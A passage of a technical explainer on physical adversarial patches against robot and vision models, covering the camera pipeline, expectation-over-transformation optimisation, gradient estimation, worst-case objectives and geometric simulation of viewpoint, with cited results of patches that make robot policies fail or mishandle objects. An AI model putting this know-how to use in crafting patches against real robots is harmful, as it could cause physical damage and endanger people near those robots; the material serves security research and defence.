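# Simulated Camera Variation in Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robots: Scaling, Perspective, Rotation, Colour Jitter and Occlusion

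## What an adversarial image must survive between the printer and the robot

An adversarial input is an image or object designed to make a vision model produce a wrong output. The early examples were photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, which caused an image classifier to assign them to the wrong category. An adversarial patch confines the change to one region of the scene, such as a printed sheet, a sticker or a cloth, and can be conspicuous. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls these evasion attacks because the attacker alters the input to a finished model, not its training. Patches are the more practical threat to robots, since a person with no access to a robot's software may still be able to leave a printed sheet in front of its cameras.

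The designer of a patch works with a digital image and a model, but the robot's model receives a photograph of a print, taken from some distance and angle under some light. Patterns that work reliably as files often fail once printed and photographed. Researchers therefore simulate the camera while they optimise, by randomly shrinking, tilting, rotating, recolouring and partly covering the pattern. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017).

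### Optimising an image against a model

Training a neural network means computing a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and using its gradient to adjust the network's parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write in essence as

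$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ around the original, for instance by capping how much any pixel may change. The procedure counts as "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. For a patch, only the allowed set differs, fixing the pixels outside the patch and letting those inside it take any value.

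NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on a model that answers questions about pictures. The model had to choose between "stop" and "go" at a red traffic light. After four steps of optimisation over the whole image, it still scored "stop" higher, at 13.1 against 11.8, but after only twenty steps "go" led by 13.7 to 5.6. When NVIDIA confined the changes to a square patch, it found the result "brittle" because it depended on exact placement, lighting and camera noise.

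The procedure needs gradients, which require white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's parameters. Under black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. For a robot, that can mean submitting images and instructions and reading the predicted movements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests both this setting and the white-box one. The other black-box method is to optimise the pattern on a model the attacker does have and hope that it also works on the target. Sources use the intermediate term "grey-box" inconsistently. NIST applies it to partial knowledge of the target, while Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, apply it to patterns transferred from another model.

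### From ink to model input

Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, divide a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and the attack itself. The camera pipeline consists of the printing and everything between the printed surface and the numbers that enter the model. Almost every stage discards or alters information.

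Printing changes an adversarial image's colours before any camera is involved. An optimiser can choose any colour a screen can display, but a printer can reproduce only some of them. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and measured the colour errors. The median error was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the colours lost about 46% of their chroma (vividness). These figures would differ with another printer or type of paper. The printing paper also affects how much light the sheet reflects and how glossy it is, and a glossy highlight can wipe out part of a pattern.

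What leaves the sheet is the room's light, filtered by the ink. A warm lamp shifts every colour, and a shadow across half the sheet changes half the pattern. The lens then fixes the size of the image. For an object of width $L$ at distance $d$, and a focal length of $f$ pixels, the width in the image is

$$L_{\mathrm{px}} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

so doubling the distance halves the width. This matters because a pattern has its own resolution. Shrestha and colleagues worked with a patch of 256 by 256 cells, 2 metres across, for viewing from the air at 5.6 centimetres per pixel. Such a patch covers only about 36 pixels in each direction, so roughly seven cells fall within the width of one pixel, and the sensor averages them. Any attack that relied on the individual cells is gone.

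The sensor and its electronics also alter the image, and *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) describes these effects layer by layer for the cameras of autonomous vehicles. The light-sensitive elements cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of filters lies over them, usually in blocks of one red, one blue and two green. Each element measures one colour, and the image processor estimates the other two from neighbouring elements, which can distort fine colour alternation in a print. Many sensors also read their rows one after another, which skews the picture if the camera is moving. The image processor then removes noise, adjusts tone and colour, and reduces the number of brightness levels. It may also crop, shrink and lossily compress the picture. Software sets the exposure from earlier images, so a large white sheet can change the exposure at which the camera records it.

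These steps differ between manufacturers. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that target individual camera types by exploiting slight differences in their optics and image processing. A print that fools a model through one camera may therefore fail to fool the same model through another.

Finally, software resizes the image to fit the model's input, which is often small. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked a robot model with a patch of 50 by 50 pixels that covered 5% of the image, which implies an input of about 224 by 224. If software shrinks a camera frame from 1,280 pixels wide to 224, a patch 200 pixels wide shrinks to 35.

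In an early experiment, reported in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested the combined effect of printing and photography. They printed faintly altered images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and measured the "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier got right again after the photograph. They selected images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence as digital files. At the largest attack strength they tested, the destruction rate was 5.1% for images made with a crude one-step method and 87.5% for images made with a more precise iterative method aimed at the least likely label.

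Separate tests with synthetic changes suggest why. Altering brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 20% of the images made by any method, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression, which damage fine structure, could destroy 80 to 90% of those made by iterative methods. However, the phone pointed straight at the page in ordinary indoor light, so the experiment provides little evidence about steep angles or long distances. It also used faint changes spread over a whole image, and Wei and colleagues point out that physical attacks generally need much stronger patterns for a sensor to detect them.

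### Robot policies and their cameras

Many of the robots in recent attack studies run a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) defines such a policy as

$$\mathbf{A}_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\mathbf{A}_{t+1} \mid \mathbf{o}_t, \mathbf{s}_t, \ell, \mu)$$

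where $\mathbf{o}_t$ stands for the images from all cameras at step $t$, $\mathbf{s}_t$ for the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, $\ell$ for the instruction and $\mu$ for a text description of the robot and its settings. The output $\mathbf{A}_{t+1}$ is an action chunk, a short run of movements that the robot carries out, in whole or in part, before the model processes new images. A close relative, the world-action model, predicts a short stretch of future images along with the actions. In both, a patch enters through $\mathbf{o}_t$ alone. It can affect the robot's state only by making the robot move.

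This arrangement is closed-loop control, in which each action changes what the cameras record next. How much the image changes depends on where the camera is. *AWAM* (2026) uses a typical layout, with one static camera and one on the robot's wrist. In the static view, a patch lying on a table keeps its shape and size, though the arm may pass in front of it. In the wrist view, the patch grows as the gripper descends, turns as the wrist turns, and can leave the frame. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore project the same simulated patch separately for each camera and use depth data to hide any part of it that lies behind an object. Pasting the same flat square into both images would simulate a pair of views that no printed sheet could produce.

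### Three gaps

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an attack's effect in simulation and its effect on physical hardware. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), the simulation mispredicted both the ranking of the patches and the size of their effect. In digital tests, patches arranged around a vehicle worked best and cut the detector's score by 85.5% on average. After printing, a patch on the vehicle itself did better, which Woo and Lee attribute to its more consistent visibility.

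A pattern optimised on one model may also have little effect on another, even when no printer or camera intervenes. Transfer is more likely when the models are related. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) warns that a patch made on a publicly released VLA model can also work on versions that others have fine-tuned from it for new tasks. In simulation tests by Liu and colleagues, one patch optimised on a policy called FastWAM lowered that policy's task success from 95.5% to 35.3%. The same patch lowered the success of a different policy, LaWAM, from 99% to 41.8%.

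Studies can easily confuse two gaps, the one between a digital image and its physical copy and the one between different models. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the technique, reports that a printed sticker placed beside a banana changed a classifier's answer from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. Brown and colleagues then tried the patch on a phone app that ran an unknown model, and it worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. The patch had also not been optimised for the printer. They suspected the printing, but the test cannot separate its effect from that of the unknown model. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) separates the two gaps and argues that better rendering has largely dealt with physical robustness, leaving transfer between models as the main obstacle. That judgement concerns painted three-dimensional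 objects such as cars, and Woo and Lee's result makes it hard to extend to flat prints.

An image that causes a wrong movement in one frame may not stop the robot from completing its task. The model can correct the error in the next frame, or the error can leave the robot somewhere it cannot recover from. Wu and colleagues measured this in simulation by removing a patch after five action chunks, about two seconds of control, and letting the robot continue with clean images. The robot finished 36.2% of the tasks, compared with 89.9% when they replaced the patch with random errors of the same size in its movements. The size of the error in a frame is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome, which depends on where a run of errors takes the robot. Their patch was a digital overlay at a fixed place in the image, so the result does not show whether a printed patch would have the same effect.

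Simulated camera variation mainly addresses the sim-to-real gap, because its transformations imitate the camera pipeline. Random transformations can also help a pattern transfer to other models, and Liu and colleagues list them among the known methods for this. But the transformations contain no information about another model's parameters or how a task unfolds.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a study's own criterion, and the criteria differ widely. Guesmi and colleagues give the two basic forms for a classifier $f$, an image $x$ and a change $\delta$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier's answer changes at all, so that $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f(x+\delta) = t$, where $t$ is a label the attacker has picked. On a robot, the untargeted version counts every failed task, including those where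 the arm stalls until time runs out. The targeted version requires the robot to do a particular thing the attacker chose, so a rate of 60% on one criterion does not indicate the rate on the other. Some studies use a criterion between these two, such as Liu and colleagues, who let the attacker choose which object the robot will mishandle but not how.

Untargeted rates also need a control, since an unfamiliar object in the scene can cause failures by itself. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a patch of random content lowered FastWAM's success from 95.5% to 62.3%, more than half the drop caused by the optimised patch. Shrestha and colleagues subtract such a baseline from every rate. Against one object detector, their patch succeeded in 4.1% of cases and an unoptimised design of the same size in 3.7%. The optimisation had a real effect against one model that labels images pixel by pixel, where the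 figures were 76.8% and 17.3%.

### The same augmentations in ordinary robot training

Most engineers know these augmentations as a way to make robots more reliable. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes policies trained entirely in simulation, with random lights, surface textures and camera positions, and further random changes to the images. The main policy succeeded in 79.2% of real pick-and-place trials. Training on these variations adjusts the model's parameters until its behaviour no longer depends on lighting or camera position. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed and uses the same kinds of variation to adjust the pattern until its effect no longer depends on those conditions.

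Training a policy this way exposes it to random textures, but that does not necessarily protect it against an optimiser that searches for the texture it handles worst. Kurakin and colleagues note that classifiers get adversarial images wrong far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise changes the image much more.

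## The theory: optimising one pattern over many simulated views

An adversarial image optimised for a single digital view can fail after a tiny change. In an early demonstration, OpenAI altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer. A zoom of 1.002 was enough to make "tabby cat" the more probable label again. In an image 300 pixels wide, that zoom moves the edges by about 0.3 pixels. OpenAI then optimised over randomly rescaled copies of the image, and the new result fooled the classifier at every scale they had chosen. EOT extends this idea to any change that software can simulate.

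### The objective

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* sets the problem up as a maximisation with a constraint:

$$\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\mathrm{adv}}\mid t(x'))\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[d(t(x'),t(x))\right]<\epsilon,\quad x'\in[0,1]^n$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the altered one, each with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. The transformation distribution $T$ sets the possible simulated changes and their probabilities. A draw $t$ might shrink the image by a tenth, turn it by eight degrees and darken it slightly, and $t(x')$ is the picture the model receives. $P(y_{\mathrm{adv}}\mid t(x'))$ is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen output for that picture, and $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ is the average over all draws.

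The constraint keeps the alteration inconspicuous. The function $d$ measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and $\epsilon$ caps the average difference. Measuring after the transformation matters most for solid objects, where $x$ is a flat texture and $t(x)$ a rendered view of the object wearing it. The paper takes $d$ in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances correspond roughly to equally visible differences. In the actual computation a penalty replaces the cap, and the optimiser maximises

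$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\mathrm{adv}}\mid t(x'))-\lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\right]$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives a subtler and usually weaker pattern.

A conspicuous patch needs no such penalty, only a boundary. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, write the patch version as

$$\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\,t\sim T}\left[P(y_{\mathrm{adv}}\mid A(t(p),x))\right]$$

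where $A$ pastes the transformed patch $t(p)$ into a scene $x$. The average now runs over scenes as well as views, so the patch cannot depend on one background. For an untargeted attack, the designer changes the quantity inside the average. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which concerns traffic signs, minimises the model's raw score for the correct class. An attack on a robot policy can keep the same structure and put an error in the predicted movements in that place.

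### Estimating the gradient

Nobody can compute the average over every possible view. However, the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, so a random sample of views gives an estimate. With $N$ sampled transformations $t_1,\dots,t_N$, and leaving out the penalty,

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_{\mathrm{adv}}\mid t(x'))\right]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_{t_i}^{\top}\,\nabla_z\log P(y_{\mathrm{adv}}\mid z)\Big|_{z=t_i(x')}$$

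The gradient with respect to $z$ gives the direction in which each pixel of the received picture should change. The matrix $J_{t_i}$ contains how much each of those pixels depends on each pixel of the pattern, so multiplying the gradient by its transpose gives the corresponding changes to the pattern. The optimiser averages the $N$ results, takes a small step, clips the pixel values to the valid range and draws new views for the next step.

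For geometric changes, $J$ is easy to obtain. Once the pose is fixed, each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so $t(x)=Mx+b$ and $J$ is $M$. If a distant view averages four cells of a pattern into one image pixel, each cell receives a quarter of that pixel's gradient.

Other steps in the camera pipeline have no useful derivative. For example, when brightness is rounded to 256 levels, the output stays constant and then jumps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and no gradient reaches the pattern. *Obfuscated Gradients* addresses this by using the real step in the forward pass and the derivative of a similar smooth function in the backward pass. Where the step barely changes the picture, that function can be the identity.

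The strength of an attack depends heavily on the quality of the substitute gradient. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, attacked a classifier that randomly transforms its own inputs, and limited the test to transformations whose exact derivatives they knew. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was 87.4%. Attacks with exact gradients cut accuracy to 26.1%, attacks that treated every transformation as the identity cut it to 41.3%, and attacks that used small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations cut it only to 65.3%. The networks may have done so badly partly because each of their output pixels could depend only on input pixels less than 11 positions away, while a crop moves pixels much further.

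A sampled gradient is right on average but noisy. For a smooth convex problem, Sitawarin and colleagues cite an error after $K$ steps of the order of

$$\frac{1}{K}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimate. Halving the second term takes four times as many steps, or four times as many independent views per step. Neural networks are not convex, so the formula is only a guide, but the effect shows up in experiments. In *DRIFT* (2025), raising the number of samples per step from 5 to 20 lowered a randomised classifier's accuracy under attack by a further 5.8 points at the smallest perturbation limit and by about 19 points at larger ones.

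Every extra view requires another pass through the model, so designers try to limit the computation. For rendered objects, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* averaged over batches of 40 views and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step. Reuse introduces bias, however. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) kept one sample through a whole run of up to about ten steps, which reduced the noise but fitted the patch too closely to that sample. When the list of views is short, an attack can use all of them instead of sampling. *VIPA* (2026), which projects a pattern with light, renders all 18 of its camera viewpoints at every step.

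A defence that withstands a basic EOT attack may still fail against a better optimised one. On a set of ten image classes, Sitawarin and colleagues' best randomised classifier was 89.0% accurate on clean images and 70.8% accurate under the basic EOT attack. With a different loss, a modified gradient and a better optimiser, the attack reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

### What becomes invariant

EOT makes the effect of one particular pattern approximately stable, on average over $T$, without changing the model's sensitivity to viewpoint and light. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* measures this stability as the probability that the model assigns the target label to a view drawn from $T$. This probability averaged 96.4% for 1,000 flat images, each tested under 1,000 random transformations. It averaged 83.4% for 200 pairs of a rendered object and a target label, with a standard deviation of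 21.7 points and a long tail of pairs that did much worse.

The model remains sensitive to transformations, and an attacker can exploit this. *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks* (2024) optimises a single perturbation to have different effects under different transformations. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses a similar procedure but aims for the same effect under all of them, so its stability must come from the objective rather than the network.

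Optimising the average over $T$ does not guarantee that the pattern works in any individual view, even one inside $T$, and a photograph captures only one view. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a related point about defences that add randomness to a model's input. It regards EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because EOT optimises against the average of many random settings but the attack is tested against just one of them.

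*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* states that there is no guarantee outside $T$. Its flat images were optimised for rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, which implies nothing about their success at 60 degrees. If a fifth of a robot's real views fall outside $T$, an attack that always succeeds within $T$ could have an overall success rate anywhere from 80% to 100%. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested images optimised for one distribution under another and found that they did not always work. Transformations missing from the optimisation weakened them.

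In physical attacks, $T$ can only approximate the real distribution of views, because nobody can model every lamp, lens and printer. A crude approximation can be good enough, as *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* showed with a 3D-printed turtle, but only physical tests can establish whether it is.

### Why robust patterns tend to be coarse

A simple case shows what averaging over views does to a pattern. Take a model whose output is a linear score, a weighted sum of pixel values, and a pattern of vertical stripes whose brightness follows a cosine with a period of $p$ pixels. Let $A$ be the stripes' contribution to the score when they line up exactly with the model's weights. If the pattern moves sideways by $\delta$ pixels, and we ignore what happens at its edges, the contribution becomes $A\cos(2\pi\delta/p)$. For a shift drawn uniformly from $-s$ to $s$, the average is

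$$\frac{1}{2s}\int_{-s}^{s}A\cos\left(\frac{2\pi\delta}{p}\right)d\delta = A\,\frac{\sin(2\pi s/p)}{2\pi s/p}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of the effect that survives.

| Stripe period | Effect left after a shift of exactly 2 pixels | Average effect, shifts up to 2 pixels | Average effect, shifts up to 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 pixels | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
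| 16 pixels | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

With a period of 4 pixels, a shift of 2 pixels swaps the dark and light stripes and reverses the effect, so the gains and losses cancel. The same shift barely matters when the period is 16. Stripes finer than 4 pixels do not always cancel exactly, but the surviving share never exceeds $p/(2\pi s)$ in size. Rescaling and rotation also move points of the pattern, with larger shifts farther from the centre, so they penalise fine detail in much the same way.

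For a linear score, averaging over shifted views is the same as blurring the pattern once. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) extend this to neural networks in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. If a network's gradient hardly changes when the image moves by a few pixels, the average gradient over all shifts is close to a blurred version of the gradient at the unshifted image. For shifts of up to 10 pixels each way, this means computing one gradient instead of 441. Giving every shift equal weight produces a uniform blur, the two-dimensional, whole-pixel counterpart of the stripe example. Dong and colleagues found that the loss varied smoothly over this range of shifts in the four networks they checked. Wider blurs gave visibly smoother patterns.

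Coarse patterns are not inherently stronger, though. If the score responded twice as strongly to stripes of period 8 as to stripes of period 16, the finer stripes would still have the larger effect under shifts of up to 2 pixels, at 1.27 compared with 0.90. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that coarse perturbations had a significant advantage only against models with defences. This fits the idea that coarse patterns help when something between the pattern and the model's decision destroys fine detail.

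A nonlinear model can behave quite differently. Suppose it has two filters for the same stripes, offset from each other by a quarter of a period, and adds the squares of their outputs. After a shift of $\delta$ the total is

$$A^2\cos^2\left(\frac{2\pi\delta}{p}\right)+A^2\sin^2\left(\frac{2\pi\delta}{p}\right)=A^2$$

which does not depend on $\delta$, so even stripes of period 4 keep their whole effect. Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position and then pool the results, so they can come close to this. Such a model may let fine detail survive a shift, though it cannot recover detail that the lens or sensor has already averaged away. In general, the average output over many views also differs from the output for one averaged view. This is why EOT runs the model on each sampled view instead of simply blurring the pattern.

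### Average success and worst-case success

If a patch always works from nine of ten equally likely approach directions and never from the tenth, its average success rate is 90%, but a robot that always arrives from the tenth direction is completely safe from it. Defenders should worry more about the reverse case, where a patch with an average of 10% may work every time on the one route a robot takes. Such differences are plausible, since some existing patches lost most of their effect when *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021) applied simulated changes of viewing angle to them.

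Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, measured both average success and success across every view, using small photographs. They attacked four classifiers with images optimised for six versions of each photograph: the original, two mirror images, a brightness change, a contrast-curve change and a crop. Averaged over the versions, equal-weight EOT succeeded in 85 to 91% of cases, but only 56 to 72% of the photographs fooled the classifier in all six. If failures had been independent, only about 38 to 57% would have done so. Failures evidently cluster on particular photographs, but the average still greatly overstates how reliably an attack works across all six versions.

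An attacker who needs every view to work can change the objective. Wang and colleagues minimise the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack succeeds, under the least favourable weighting of the transformations:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p_i}\left[L_{\mathrm{adv}}(t(x+\delta))\right],\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the change to the image, $p_i$ is the distribution for the $i$th kind of transformation and $w_i$ is its weight. Fixing every weight at $1/K$ gives EOT. Shifting weight towards the hardest transformations raised the share of photographs that succeeded in all six versions to between 60 and 77%. Average success also rose by about one point, while success on the unaltered version fell by about one point. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, go further and replace the average with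 a maximum over transformations.

When only the worst case counts, each step depends on a single view, and the optimisation can jump from one view to another. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) keeps sampling, but draws views with a higher current loss more often. The logarithm in the original EOT objective also shifts influence slightly towards harder views. The gradient of $\log P$ with respect to the model's raw score for the target is $1-P$, so a view at 99% probability contributes almost nothing and a view at 1% contributes almost fully. If the optimiser averaged $P$ itself, this factor would be $P(1-P)$, and views where the attack was failing would contribute very little.

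The choice between such schemes seems to matter less than the choice between average and worst-case measurement. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) balanced seven transformations by another method. At first the vertical flip dominated the others. After a correction, the method beat the min-max approach by only 0.6 and 1.1 points on two sets of photographs.

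Testing an attack on a finite random sample of views cannot rule out other views where it fails. If it fails in 1% of the views in $T$, a test on 100 random views has a 37% chance of finding no failures.

### The cost of a wider distribution

It might seem safest for an attacker to include every conceivable view in $T$. With the size and contrast of the pattern fixed, this has a price. Let $V(T)$ be the best average score any allowed pattern can reach on $T$. If half of a wider distribution comes from $T_1$ and half from $T_2$, then

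$$V\left(\tfrac12T_1+\tfrac12T_2\right)\le\tfrac12V(T_1)+\tfrac12V(T_2)$$

because one pattern must now do the work of two. The two sides are equal only if a single pattern is best for both halves. On the views in $T_1$, moreover, no compromise pattern can beat the pattern that is best for $T_1$ alone.

In the stripe example, doubling the largest shift from 2 to 4 pixels eliminates the average effect of stripes of period 8 and reduces the effect of stripes of period 16 from 0.90 to 0.64. Stripes of period 32 would still have an average effect of 0.90 at the larger shift, if the model responds to them and they fit on the patch. A patch that covers 35 pixels of the model's input has room for about nine stripes of period 4 but only one of period 32. There are far fewer coarse patterns than fine ones, so the optimiser has a smaller set to search.

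Fendley and colleagues measured the trade-off for rotation. They optimised patches for 100 target labels over each of several ranges of angle, then tested them at every angle on 512 photographs. Patches optimised over a wide range had a lower peak success rate but a higher average. They suggest this may be because different parts of a patch compete to be effective at different angles, and a wide range forces a compromise between them. The patches were tested digitally on the same classifier used to optimise them, so the result isolates the effect of the range.

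An attacker can recover some of the lost effectiveness by making the pattern stronger. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* reports that wider distributions generally need larger perturbations, and that robustness to rotation alone needs a smaller perturbation than robustness to rotation, shifts and rescaling together. For patches, the main way to increase strength is to increase size. Fendley and colleagues saw success drop sharply once the patch was narrower than 30% of the image. They also found that a large, partly transparent patch could do better than a small opaque one with the same total opacity. No pattern can work if $T$ replaces every pixel with a random value, because the picture then contains nothing of the pattern.

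Optimising over a wider range of transformations can help. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) widened the range in stages from shifts, which have two adjustable numbers, to homographies, which have eight. Success on a second model, which was not used in the optimisation, rose at each stage. Distortions more flexible than homographies did not necessarily increase it further. The comparison involved one pair of models and measured transfer between them, so it does not show that the same range of transformations is best for a printed sheet in front of a camera.

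*Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) notes that the combination of transformations in $T$ affects how robust a patch is, but that no algorithm finds the best combination for a given situation. The attacker usually does not control the camera, and so has to guess how it will move when choosing $T$. Knowing the robot's route lets the attacker optimise for a few views and get a stronger patch of the same size, instead of weakening it to cover views the robot may never have.

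## Simulating geometry: size, rotation, perspective and shaped surfaces

When a camera moves, each point of a printed pattern lands on a different pixel. *AdvScene* (2026) tested how far a camera could move from its original position before a patch stopped working, and compared several kinds of simulated change. Simulating cropping, shifting, rotation, rescaling and perspective during optimisation gave the patch most of its range. When the optimisation included only blur, noise and compression, or only lower resolution and coarser colour levels, the attack's success rate stayed close to zero at most distances and angles.

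### Size, rotation, position and skew

To move a pattern in software, write each of its points as $(u,v)$, measured from the centre, and append a 1. A 3 by 3 matrix then turns $(u,v,1)$ into a position in the image. Scaling by a factor $s$, rotation by an angle $\alpha$, translation by $(a,b)$ and skew by $k$ have the matrices

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}s&0&0\\0&s&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad R=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha&-\sin\alpha&0\\\sin\alpha&\cos\alpha&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad D=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&a\\0&1&b\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&k&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

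Multiplying them combines the changes. Any such combination is an affine transformation, which keeps parallel lines parallel.

To draw each image pixel, the software uses the inverse matrix to find the matching point on the pattern, then usually blends the four nearest cells. The blending weights are the entries of the matrix $J$ that carries gradients back to the pattern. At long range, many cells can fall within one pixel. If a pixel covers seven by seven cells, a sensor averages all 49, but the software blends only four. Unless the software blurs the pattern first, the simulated view keeps detail that a photograph would lose.

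**Scaling** stands for a change of distance. By the pinhole formula, a camera with a focal length of 300 pixels records a sheet 20 cm wide at 0.8 m as

$$\frac{300\times 0.2}{0.8}=75\ \text{pixels}$$

and at 1.6 m as about 37. If software then shrinks the frame from 640 pixels wide to 224, about 26 and 13 pixels remain. At 13 pixels, the picture has room for about six pairs of dark and light stripes, whatever the print contains. Optimising over scale encourages a pattern to work at every distance in the range, so the farthest view limits how much it can rely on fine detail.

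The flat images in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* had to stay adversarial at scale factors from 0.9 to 1.4, so the largest view was about 1.6 times the size of the smallest. A robot that halves its distance to a sheet doubles the sheet's apparent size, which is a larger change than that range covers.

Resizing can also change a pattern's proportions. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels resized to 224 by 224 shrinks more in width than in height, so the square sheet at 0.8 m ends up about 26 pixels wide and 35 high. The matrix is $S$ with different factors for width and height. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021), which describes an attack that projects light onto road signs, included this distortion in its simulated views.

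The order in which an optimiser samples viewing distances can also affect the result. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface of a simulated bottle so that a gripper with a wrist camera would move towards the bottle instead of its proper target. The bottle succeeded in 73.7% of trials when they sampled all distances evenly throughout. Starting with distant views and moving to near ones raised this to 80.4%, while going from near to distant lowered it to 67.0%. In the near-to-distant order, the distant views blurred fine detail that the optimiser had already found.

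**Rotation** in the image plane simulates a camera rolling about its line of sight, as wrist cameras constantly do, or someone turning a sheet beneath an overhead camera. A standard convolutional network has no built-in invariance to rotation, so the pattern has to work at each angle. Fendley and colleagues found that a wide range of angles lowers the peak success rate.

**Translation** simulates sideways movement of the sheet or the camera. It helps a pattern work anywhere in the frame and at any offset from the pixel grid. Many robot models divide their input into squares 14 or 16 pixels wide, and a patch 26 pixels wide spans two or three of these in each direction. A shift of a few pixels changes which part of the pattern falls in which square.

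**Skew** slides each row sideways in proportion to its height, which turns a square into a parallelogram. Together with rotation and scaling, it can imitate an oblique view of a distant sheet. For instance, a skew of $k=0.5$ stretches the square by 28% in one direction and compresses it by 22% in the perpendicular direction. The ratio of the compressed length to the stretched length is 0.61, the cosine of about 52 degrees, so the result looks like a sheet tilted by 52 degrees and brought somewhat closer. Optimising over skew encourages tolerance of such tilts, as long as the sheet is far away compared with its size.

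### Tilt and perspective

A nearby sheet looks different when it tilts, because its near edge appears larger than its far edge. Suppose the centre of a sheet lies straight ahead of the camera at distance $d$, and the sheet tilts by an angle $\theta$ about a horizontal line through its centre. With $u$ and $v$ in metres and image positions measured from the middle of the frame, a point appears at

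$$x=\frac{fu}{d+v\sin\theta},\qquad y=\frac{fv\cos\theta}{d+v\sin\theta}$$

In matrix form, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix}f&0&0\\0&f\cos\theta&0\\0&\sin\theta&d\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

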